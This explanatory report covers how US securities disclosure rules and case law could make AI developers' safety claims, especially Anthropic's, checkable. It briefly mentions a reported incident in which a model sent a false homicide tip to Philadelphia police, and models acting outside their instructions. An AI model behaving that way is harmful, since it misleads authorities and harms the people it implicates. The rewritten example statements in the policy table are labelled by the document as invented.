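# What Mandatory Financial Disclosures Could Reveal About AI Developers' Safety Risks

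## What listed companies must disclose, and which AI developers are covered

A company that sells shares to the public must publish information about its business, finances and risks, a duty known as securities disclosure. In the United States, this duty comes from the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both acts, and investors who lose money because of a false statement can also sue.

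The duty to disclose is new for companies whose main business is building large AI models. Until 2026, most of them were private or belonged to groups that made their money from other businesses. SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

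These developers make many safety claims, meaning public statements about the dangers of their models or the measures they take against those dangers. Some appear in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that sets capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. Outsiders mostly have to trust these claims, because the developer runs most of the tests and chooses what to publish. A safety claim is checkable if it is specific enough that someone with an independent record could show it to be false. Securities filings might help supply that record. The company writes them too, but its executives sign them and can be liable for errors in them.

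The case for compulsory disclosure is that buyers of shares cannot inspect the company, while its managers know its condition and gain from a high share price. Congress required companies to disclose this information and left buyers to judge the investment. The SEC does not vouch for what companies write. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that any claim to the contrary is a criminal offence. SEC staff read drafts and ask questions about them, but do not test whether a model is as safe as its developer claims.

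### The forms and their deadlines

A company's first large filing is its registration statement, on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which is written for buyers and contains audited accounts, a description of the business, management's discussion of the results, legal proceedings and risk factors (descriptions of what makes the investment risky). The S-1 has no fixed filing date, but it must take effect before the company can sell any shares. Companies usually amend it several times before then. Anthropic filed its third amendment two days before trading began, and it still gave an estimated range of $70 to $78 a share instead of a final price.

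After that, the company files regular reports. Form 10-K is the annual report, which contains audited accounts and updates much of the narrative in the prospectus. Form 10-Q is a shorter report with unaudited accounts, due after each of the first three quarters. US companies have had to file it since 1970, according to Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting* (2026). The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the financial and certain other information in both reports.

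Listed companies must report certain major events on Form 8-K, often within four business days. The SEC's company guide *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) gives examples such as signing or ending a major contract, completing an acquisition, changing auditors, and the departure of a director or principal officer. Material cybersecurity incidents were added in 2023. The list does not include a model acting outside its instructions or crossing a danger threshold in testing.

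A company's deadlines for periodic reports depend on its size and how long it has been reporting. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to change the filer categories, describes the current ones. A large accelerated filer has at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors, has been reporting for twelve months and has filed at least one annual report. It must file its 10-K within 60 days of the end of its fiscal year and its 10-Q within 40 days of the end of the quarter. Accelerated filers, the middle group, have 75 and 40 days, and all other filers have 90 and 45.

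Because of the twelve-month condition, SpaceX and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies in the world, currently have the same deadlines as the smallest companies. SpaceX ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer on the cover of its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September, and Anthropic ticked the same box on its registration statement. SpaceX's first 10-K is therefore due by 31 March 2027, and so is Anthropic's if its financial year is the calendar year.

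The SEC's filer-status proposal of May 2026 would loosen the schedule further. No company could become a large accelerated filer until it had been reporting for 60 months, which the SEC describes as "a minimum five-year on-ramp for every new registrant, regardless of public float". During those five years, a newly listed AI developer of any size could use the slower deadlines and lighter disclosure requirements now reserved for smaller companies, and would not need an auditor's opinion on its internal financial controls.

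A separate proposal from the same month would let companies replace the quarterly 10-Q with a half-yearly Form 10-S. As Bell, Ben-Tzur and colleagues explain in *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10‑S*, a company would opt in by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K or registration statement, and the new form would ask for the same narrative and financial information as the 10-Q, but covering six months. Someone following the filings of a developer that opted in would get two scheduled reports a year instead of four. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published on 24 November when the plan was still a proposal, four accounting scholars argue that the SEC overstates the plan's benefits and understates its harms.

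### Materiality

Much of what these forms require is limited to "material" information, a term defined by two Supreme Court decisions. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and proposed to take over its assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document sent to shareholders before the vote omitted facts about how much control National already had over TSC. The court of appeals had defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose, since companies afraid of liability would bury their shareholders in trivia. The Court's stricter test asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that the omitted fact *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote, meaning that it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

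*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to the ordinary buying and selling of shares, and to events that may never happen. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, while it was in talks with Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 it endorsed Combustion's offer, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that cutoff and adopted a formula from an earlier appeals case, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), under which courts weigh the probability that the event will occur against its anticipated magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity".

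If the event has probability *p* and would cost the company *M*, its weight is roughly *p* × *M*, although the Court set no cut-off and did not require a calculation. The rule matters for AI because most of the dangers that developers discuss have not happened yet. A one-in-twenty chance that a regulator will force a developer to withdraw its main model can be material long before any regulator acts. But *p* is hard to estimate, because nobody has long records of the theft or misbehaviour of frontier models like those insurers have for house fires. The company's managers make the estimate first, and an outsider who disagrees has little evidence with which to challenge it.

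A company does not have to disclose information just because it is material. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading where there is no duty to disclose. A developer with an alarming test result must publish it only if one of the forms requires that kind of information, or if omitting it would make something the company has already told investors misleading. The requirements most likely to cover such a result are those on risk factors and on loss contingencies, which are possible losses from existing situations such as lawsuits.

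### When a private company must register

A company must follow the reporting rules if it lists its shares on a US exchange, completes a registered public offering, or has widely held shares. Only the third condition can apply to a company that wants to stay private. It applies when the company has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people or institutions wealthy or expert enough to protect their own interests). A company that meets this threshold at the end of its financial year has 120 days to register, as the SEC noted when it added the threshold to its rules.

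Any serious AI developer far exceeds the asset threshold, but it can much more easily stay under the limit on shareholders. People who received their shares under an employee compensation plan do not count, which excludes most of a start-up's staff. According to Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, customers who hold shares through the same broker generally count as a single record holder. The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google into registering in 2004. Congress raised it in the 2012 Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act.

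A developer can therefore raise very large sums while publishing almost nothing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* puts the value of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $852 billion when it began going public. OpenAI had never had to file a 10-K before then. Private sales to accredited investors need no prospectus. The SEC's *Information about some companies not available* lists the required disclosures for shares issued under employee plans as "None".

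### What a confidential draft hides

A company that intends to list can first submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially. Congress created this option for smaller companies in the JOBS Act, and the SEC extended it to all companies in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). The draft can contain everything a finished prospectus would, including risk factors and accounts. SEC staff review it and the company revises it. The company must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it pitches the shares to investors. The SEC kept this requirement when it later changed the procedure, according to KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations*.

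The correspondence between SEC staff and the company stays private longer. The staff release it no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities*. For Anthropic, that means about mid-December 2026. The letters would show whether the staff ever pressed the company to support a statement about safety. If a company abandons its offering, the drafts and letters can stay private permanently, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*.

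Anthropic and OpenAI, the best-known stand-alone developers, both filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Anthropic announced its draft in a notice of two short paragraphs, which gave no details except that the company had not yet set the number of shares or the price. OpenAI followed a week later, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (quoted in Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026).

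OpenAI has since postponed its listing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). The delay also postpones OpenAI's obligation to publish its own account of its risks.

Secrecy of this kind covers only the company's own filings. SpaceX's S-1 became public on 20 May 2026, before Anthropic had submitted its draft, and described a contract under which Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. Readers quoted the passage the same day in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread started by the user cachecow. At the full rate, payments from July 2026 onwards would total about $44 billion. Microsoft's accounts have similarly revealed some of the finances of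 OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion.

### The main developers in December 2026

| Developer | Position | What it files | Where the model business appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Listed in the US for many years | 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K, on the fastest deadlines | Inside much larger segments |
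| SpaceX, with xAI | On Nasdaq since June 2026 | 10-Q and 8-K; first 10-K due by 31 March 2027 | In an AI segment, mixed with the social network X and computing leases |
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | S-1 and amendments; periodic reports from now on | It is the company |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft since June 2026, no listing before 2027 | Nothing public yet | Only in other companies' filings |
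| Zhipu, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Hong Kong prospectus, annual and half-yearly reports; nothing to the SEC | It is the company |
| Tencent, Alibaba | Listed in Hong Kong; Alibaba also in New York | Hong Kong reports; Alibaba also files Form 20-F, the annual report for foreign companies | Inside much larger groups |
| DeepSeek, Mistral AI | Private | Nothing to the SEC | Not visible |

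An AI developer's disclosure duties depend on its corporate history and have little to do with how capable or dangerous its models are. xAI came under disclosure rules because SpaceX bought it and then went public. DeepSeek does not have to report to investors in the United States, even though people use its models all over the world.

### The same business in companies of different sizes

A covered company's filings may still omit its model business, because materiality is judged relative to the whole company. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of a failure that would cost it $2 billion, which is a probability-weighted loss of $100 million. Tunguz's *SpaceX S1 analysis* puts the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment at $3.2 billion. For a stand-alone company of that size, the weighted loss would equal about 3% of a year's revenue and the full loss more than 60%, which no reasonable investor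 would ignore. For SpaceX as a whole, which took in $18.7 billion that year, the figures are 0.5% and 11%. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, they are 0.03% and 0.6%. Alphabet's lawyers could leave out such a risk with some confidence, even though the model and the danger are the same.

SpaceX also shows how fast the answer can change. AI brought in 17% of its revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the unit that contains X and xAI made only $818 million (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026, citing the prospectus). By the third quarter, AI revenue had reached $7.6 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026), just over half of the company's $14.6 billion total (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026).

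Investors can learn little about xAI's own models from most of this growth. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rent alone would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the segment's revenue. If a serious fault drove many customers away from Grok, xAI's chatbot, the effect could still be hard to find in the segment's results. The large technology groups' accounts reveal even less about their models. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet combined the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared expenses under "Alphabet-level activities".

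A problem can be material even if it is small relative to the company. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), SEC staff warned against treating every error in company accounts below 5% as immaterial. The factors they listed include whether the error concerns a part of the business that the company has presented as important to its operations or profits. The big groups have told investors for years that AI is central to their future, which makes it harder for them to argue that a serious problem with their models is too small to mention. Heavy spending on AI also makes that argument harder. SpaceX's AI segment supplied 17% of the company's revenue in 2025 but took about 61% of its capital expenditure, on Tunguz's figures.

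Anthropic has no larger business to dilute the risk, and it has made safety part of what it offers investors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose, on the cover of its prospectus, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". An investor could argue that evidence of irresponsible development is material to such a company even when the immediate cost is small. No court has yet ruled on that argument for an AI developer.

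## Turning a safety claim into a statement that can be checked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls reducing the risks from the company's models "a top priority for us" and promises a published report on those risks every three to six months. Readers can check the promise against the reports' publication dates, but no evidence could disprove the claim about priorities, because Anthropic does not say what it would do differently if safety mattered less to it.

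A safety claim needs four things if readers are to check it or trust it. It must be specific, including about how much it covers, because a company that tests one model in ten can truthfully say "we test our models for dangerous abilities". It needs a date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a critic has to know which one was in force at the time. It needs a record that the company does not control, such as a court file, a customer's logs or the findings of an external evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety reports). Finally, the company must face a penalty if the claim is false. Outsiders can refute a claim without one, but the threat of a penalty gives readers some reason to trust a claim that they cannot check yet.

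Exact wording does not by itself make a claim checkable. One of the dangers Anthropic's policy covers is that AI could take over AI research and double the pace of progress. The company defines doubling to mean that if AI would normally improve ninefold in a year, it would have to improve about 81-fold. But the threshold counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it has been, so an outsider who knows exactly what the threshold means may still have no way to tell whether the company has passed it.

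### How the law treats different kinds of statement

US law makes it easier for investors to sue over a false statement in a company's registration statement than over one on its website. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, anyone who bought the shares can sue the company over an untrue or missing material fact in the registration statement, without showing that the company meant to deceive. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, also covers websites and blog posts, but an investor suing under it has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

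Vague self-praise, which lawyers call puffery, is the legally safest thing a company can publish. Courts dismiss legal claims based on puffery because no reasonable investor would rely on it. Anthropic's expectation that it will "lead the industry" in practices that reduce AI risks would probably count as puffery.

A statement of present fact is much riskier. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper television a month earlier, her statement is false, and under Section 11 it does not matter that she didn't know. If she says only that she believes they have the highest resolution, the statement is still true, because it asserts her own belief.

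Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. It wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

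A company can still be liable for a statement that begins with "we believe." It is liable if it does not really hold the belief, or if the sentence contains a false fact, for example if the chief executive says her televisions are the best *because* they use a patented technology, and they don't. An opinion can also mislead readers about its basis. In an example from the ruling that the law firm Proskauer highlights, a company's opinion about its legal position could be misleading if the company never consulted a lawyer, because investors may assume that someone looked into it. A company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. The pension funds complained that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether the funds had identified an omission that made the opinion misleading.

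Most conclusions about the dangers of AI are opinions in this sense. Suppose a developer writes that it believes its model cannot give much help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer would not be liable just because the model later gave such help, but it could be if its own staff had concluded the opposite or if it had never run the relevant tests. Checking the claim therefore requires evidence about what the developer did and knew, as well as about the model.

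Saying nothing is often safer than giving an opinion. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken the SEC's Item 303, which requires companies to disclose known trends likely to have a material effect on their results.

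The Supreme Court held unanimously that violating Item 303 is not enough on its own to support a private suit under Rule 10b-5. The rule covers half-truths, in which a speaker says something accurate but leaves out a critical qualification, but not pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing on the subject. A developer that publishes nine reassuring test results and leaves out an alarming tenth may have told a half-truth, but investors cannot sue under this rule if it publishes no results at all. The SEC can still act against a company that withholds information that SEC forms require, and investors can sue under Section 11 if a registration statement omits required facts.

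### The safe harbor for forecasts

Most of a developer's safety policy consists of management's plans and objectives for its products and services. Congress classed these as forecasts in 1995 and gave companies special protection for them. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors cannot win a private suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could turn out differently, or if the investors cannot prove that the people who made or approved it knew it was false. A report by an outside reviewer hired by the company also counts as a forecast to the extent that it assesses one of the company's own. The section does not require companies to update a forecast that has gone out of date.

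The safe harbor does not restrict the SEC, and it protects only companies that were already subject to the reporting rules when they made the statement. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus have no protection under this law. The promises in its July policy also seem to be unprotected, because Anthropic was not yet a reporting company. If it repeats those promises in its first 10-K, with suitable warnings, they should be protected.

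A company outside the safe harbor can still use "bespeaks caution", an older defence that judges developed for forecasts with adequate warnings. Both public and private companies can rely on it, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). A newly listing company mainly loses the statutory rule that the investor must prove actual knowledge.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

The best-known test of these distinctions concerned computer security claims by SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing computer systems. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into an update of its main product, Orion, which government agencies and businesses used throughout the United States. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

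On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It had never before charged a security chief over cybersecurity. The SEC objected to what the company had told investors in its filings and written elsewhere, including in a "Security Statement" on its website that described how SolarWinds controlled employees' access to its network, enforced its password policy, monitored the network and developed software securely.

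Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds on 18 July 2024. Neither side had presented evidence yet, so he had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024) goes through the ruling claim by claim.

Judge Engelmayer allowed the claims over the Security Statement to proceed. SolarWinds had written there that it strictly limited access to its network. The SEC alleged that the company gave employees administrator rights on a "largely indiscriminate basis", and that a security researcher had warned it that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. Engelmayer found that, on these allegations, Brown knew the statement was false. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. Engelmayer rejected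 this because investors can read public websites too, and added that the failings mattered more because customers came to SolarWinds for security.

The judge dismissed the claims over SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts. He found that the statements in them were puffery because they did not describe the company's practices in enough detail for a reasonable investor to rely on them.

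The SEC also lost its claims about the filings. SolarWinds had used the same cybersecurity risk factor from its 2018 registration statement until the attack. The SEC called it boilerplate, but the judge thought it described the company's risks "in stark and dire terms", and noted that courts had punished companies for such warnings only where the danger had already materialised. He also rejected the claim over the 8-K announcing the attack. In it, SolarWinds said it was still investigating "whether, and to what extent" attackers had exploited the flaw, although the SEC alleged that it already knew the infected software had tried to contact outside servers. Engelmayer pointed out that SolarWinds had filed the report two days after discovering the attack and had disclosed that up to 18,000 customers were vulnerable. Its shares fell more than 16% that day.

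The SEC had also argued that weak computer security broke the rules on internal accounting controls, because those rules require companies to protect their assets. The judge rejected this argument, saying it would let the SEC regulate padlocks on storage sheds. If other courts agree, the SEC could not treat the theft of an AI model as an accounting failure.

The statement that created the most legal risk for SolarWinds was on its website, and no securities rule had required the company to publish it. In the risk factor, SolarWinds had warned of what might happen, and the worse the warning sounded, the harder it was to call it misleading. In the 8-K, it had described an investigation that was still under way. On the website, it described specific practices in the present tense, because it wanted to win over customers, who ask what a supplier does. The SEC could compare that description with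 the company's internal assessments. AI developers are in a similar position, because their most detailed safety claims also appear in policies and system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks), which they write partly to reassure customers and governments.

The SEC never proved that the Security Statement was false. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that in a 2025 joint statement of undisputed facts, the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had implemented practices that the Security Statement described, including role-based access and enforcement of password complexity. In July the parties told the judge that they had agreed in principle to settle, but no settlement followed. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means that it cannot bring the same claims again. It gave no view on the merits.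 Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025), described the decision as an exercise of discretion that did not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on other cases.

The outcome also shows why a company should specify what its claim covers. A company can have a working password policy and still have a server with a terrible password. "We enforce password complexity" leaves unclear how many exceptions would make it false. A single exception would disprove the claim that "every server that holds source code requires a password of at least 16 characters." The researcher who reported "solarwinds123" could have disproved a claim of that kind without access to the company's internal files.

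### Six statements from a 2026 safety policy

The table below applies these categories to six statements from the July version of Anthropic's policy. The grades are a judgement about how a court might treat each statement. The dates, numbers and results in the rewritten versions are invented.

| What Anthropic wrote | Grade | A version that evidence could refute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigating the risks from its models is "a top priority for us" | Puffery | "At least 15% of our computing capacity in 2027 will go to safety research. An outside auditor will publish the figure by 31 March 2028." |
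| It will test for automated AI research before other fields, because this "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" | Opinion | "In May 2026 we gave our best model 50 tasks each in AI research, robotics and energy. It scored highest in AI research. All the scores are in the appendix." |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" for protection against known types of chemical and biological weapons | Forecast | "During 2027 nobody in our bug bounty programme will get a public model to answer all ten of our banned test questions. Participants may publish their results after 90 days." |
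| Its protections include filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Present fact, within a promise | "On 1 June 2026 an outside tester tried the same 1,000 attacks on our original and current filters. The current filters stopped at least as many." |
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Forecast | Already checkable |
| It will share full Risk Reports with "at least 200" employees | Forecast | "Each Risk Report will state how many employees received the full version, and an outside reviewer will confirm the number from our access logs." |

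The opinion about AI research shows how *Omnicare* could apply. A reader may assume that Anthropic compared the model's abilities in several fields before choosing where to concentrate its tests. If it had not, the opinion could mislead readers even if it was right. The rewritten version describes the comparison so that readers can judge it.

The forecast about weapons protection has a different weakness. The criteria call for a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which discusses the February version, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected that the developer making the argument also decides whether it is strong. The rewritten forecast instead relies on the results of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding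 flaws. This forecast covers less than the original, since an attacker might succeed where the participants failed, but one successful participant could disprove it.

Even a precise promise is hard to enforce. If Anthropic published its next Risk Report after eight months, it would clearly have missed its deadline, but an investor who sued would have to show more than that, because a company does not lie by announcing a plan it sincerely intends to carry out. Statements about what the company has already done are easier to challenge, because the safe harbor does not cover statements of past fact such as "We shared the last report with 212 employees." Someone following a developer should therefore note the promises in its policy, wait until they fall due, and look for a statement that it did what it promised.

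Anthropic has said that it will create some of the independent records this requires. About once a year, it plans to commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether those procedures made the models safe. The policy also provides for outside reviews of some Risk Reports, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information. For now, the policy's most easily checked statements concern dates and numbers of readers, and Anthropic could fulfill all of them and still release a dangerous model.

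### Whether liability makes companies say less

If specific statements are the ones that lead to lawsuits, a careful lawyer will tell the company to be vague. There is some evidence that this happens. Amanda Rose, a law professor at Vanderbilt, links the missing safe harbor to companies not sharing projections when they go public (Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor*). Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had replaced precise language with vague language throughout its February policy. He also asked whether it described its safety plans as goals rather than commitments to avoid breaching the AI safety laws of California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act). In the policy, Anthropic gives another reason for the softer commitments: it does not want to bind itself to costly safeguards that its competitors can ignore.

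A more serious worry is that companies could stop recording risks internally. Security executives feared that the SolarWinds case would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The SEC had used Brown's warnings to colleagues as evidence against him. If AI safety staff stopped recording alarming test results, the public would lose information and the developer would manage the danger less well.

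Readers lose less from vaguer public claims than it seems, because they lose very little when a company withdraws a statement that nobody could have checked. Companies also have reasons outside securities law to be specific. SolarWinds wrote its Security Statement voluntarily because customers wanted to know how it protected them, and a bank or government department choosing an AI model will ask similar questions. The prospect of going public did not stop Anthropic from publishing numbers. Its July policy, which includes deadlines and a minimum of 200 readers, took effect about a month after the company submitted its draft registration statement.

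Detail alone does not create liability either. SolarWinds gave its critics plenty of detail, but much of it accurately described what the company did, which helped its defence. A developer that has run a test can describe it accurately at little legal risk. The hard case is a developer that has found something alarming and has no duty to publish it. Pressure to disclose the finding must then come from outsiders who already know about it.

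## Reading the risk factors

The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, start on page 26 and fill about 90 pages. Many cover ordinary hazards such as competition and regulation. Someone checking a safety claim has to find the few sentences that make factual claims about the company's models and work out which questions they leave unanswered.

### What Item 105 requires

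Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's instructions for the narrative parts of company filings, governs the risk factors section. It requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", according to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*. The company must give each risk its own subheading, explain concisely how the risk affects the company, and write in plain English. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages near the front.

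The SEC rewrote the rule in 2020 because companies kept listing risks that any business faces, though it had discouraged this for years. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Approves Final Amendments Modernizing Disclosure Requirements of Regulation S-K* (2020) quotes the SEC: "it is not uncommon for companies to include generic risks". The rule now asks for "material" factors instead of the "most significant" ones. Grant Thornton's *SEC updates certain Regulation S-K disclosures* lists the other changes, including the summary and a requirement to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading. According to National Law Review, the SEC hoped the text would become more tailored to each company and perhaps shorter.

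A developer that puts its AI warnings under the separate heading "General Risk Factors" is treating them as risks that any company might have.

Item 105 does not require a company to say how likely a risk is, how much it could cost or what the company is doing about it. A developer can comply by writing that its models might help someone build a weapon, without saying whether it has tested them for this ability or how they scored. Two developers could publish the same sentence even if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. Companies also do not have to rank their risks, so a reader cannot infer from a warning's position how seriously managers take it.

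### Telling a specific disclosure from boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that a company could have copied from another company's filing. The simplest test is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the sentence is still true. Meta wrote in its annual report for 2024 that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which a supermarket could also say about its own products. The example comes from *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a Maastricht University study of AI warnings in US annual reports.

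Named events, dates and numbers are signs of an informative risk factor only if they concern the company itself. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, warned that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, might bring compliance costs and penalties. That warning includes a name and a date, but thousands of companies with European business could have written it. The IT company Cognizant was slightly more specific. It gave no figure, but it connected the risk to its own work by saying that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias can be costly enough to affect its profit margins.

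A fully specific sentence might read, "On 18 July 2026 one of our models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police." This sentence is invented, but a caption in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) says that Philadelphia police officials described such an event. No other developer could have copied the sentence, and the police have their own record of what happened.

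It also helps to compare the same passage across several competitors' filings. If all of them use a phrase, it probably came from their lawyers or an older prospectus. If only one uses it, somebody probably had a reason to write it, though the reason could be a greater danger, a more open company or just a different law firm. If four developers warn that their models could help with weapons and a fifth does not, the omission is worth asking about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues built a free web tool that makes such comparisons easier by searching annual reports by keyword, company, year and section.

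### Warnings about things that have already happened

The tense of a warning matters as much as its detail, because a company may warn that something could happen when it already has. This is called a hypothetical risk statement. Lawyers treat it as a kind of half-truth, so investors can sue over it under Rule 10b-5.

One of the main cases concerns Google+, a social network that Google has since closed. Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) sets out the following allegations by the State of Rhode Island, which had sued on behalf of its employees' pension fund. From 2015 a bug let outside developers collect profile details that users had marked as private. Google discovered it in March 2018, during the uproar over Facebook's handling of user data. Its activity logs covered only the previous two weeks, so it could only estimate the number of people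 exposed, which it put in the hundreds of thousands. Senior executives chose not to disclose the bug after legal and policy staff warned them in April that disclosure would trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress.

On 23 April Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed its 10-Q, in which it referred readers to the risk factors in its last annual report and stated that they had not materially changed. It did the same in July. In the annual report, Alphabet had warned that concerns about privacy "could" damage its reputation. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug on 8 October, and Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days.

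A lower court dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the claims over the two 10-Qs but agreed that investors could not sue over ten other statements. It held that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it has happened.

Alphabet had argued that it fixed the bug before it filed, that no financial or medical data had leaked, and that its revenue had grown. Ikuta rejected these arguments. She wrote that in a business that depends on trust, fixing the bug did not remove the consequences of three years of exposure, and that an incident can be material without an immediate financial effect. A court might respond the same way to an AI developer that found a dangerous behaviour in a released model, trained it out, and then described such behaviour in its next filing as only a possibility.

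The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) dealt with a company that did not yet know how much damage it would suffer. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on more than 30 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 250,000 of them took. According to the shareholders, Facebook employees raised concerns in September 2015, and an executive told Cambridge Analytica that December that it had broken Facebook's rules. In 2016 Cambridge Analytica's chief executive refused to certify that it had deleted the data. Yet Facebook warned in its February 2017 annual report that a failure to prevent improper access "could result in the loss or misuse" of user data. Facebook's shares fell nearly 18% in the week after newspapers published the full story in March 2018.

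The judges disagreed about which event Facebook had presented as hypothetical. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting in part, thought Facebook had warned of harm to its business and reputation, and that the shareholders had not shown it knew of any such harm when it filed. The majority held that it was enough that the improper access had already happened, regardless of the harm that followed. This matters for AI because a safety incident can happen long before it hurts sales. On Bumatay's view, a developer could keep describing the theft of its model as a possibility until the theft damaged its business, while the majority's view would require it to stop when it learned of the theft.

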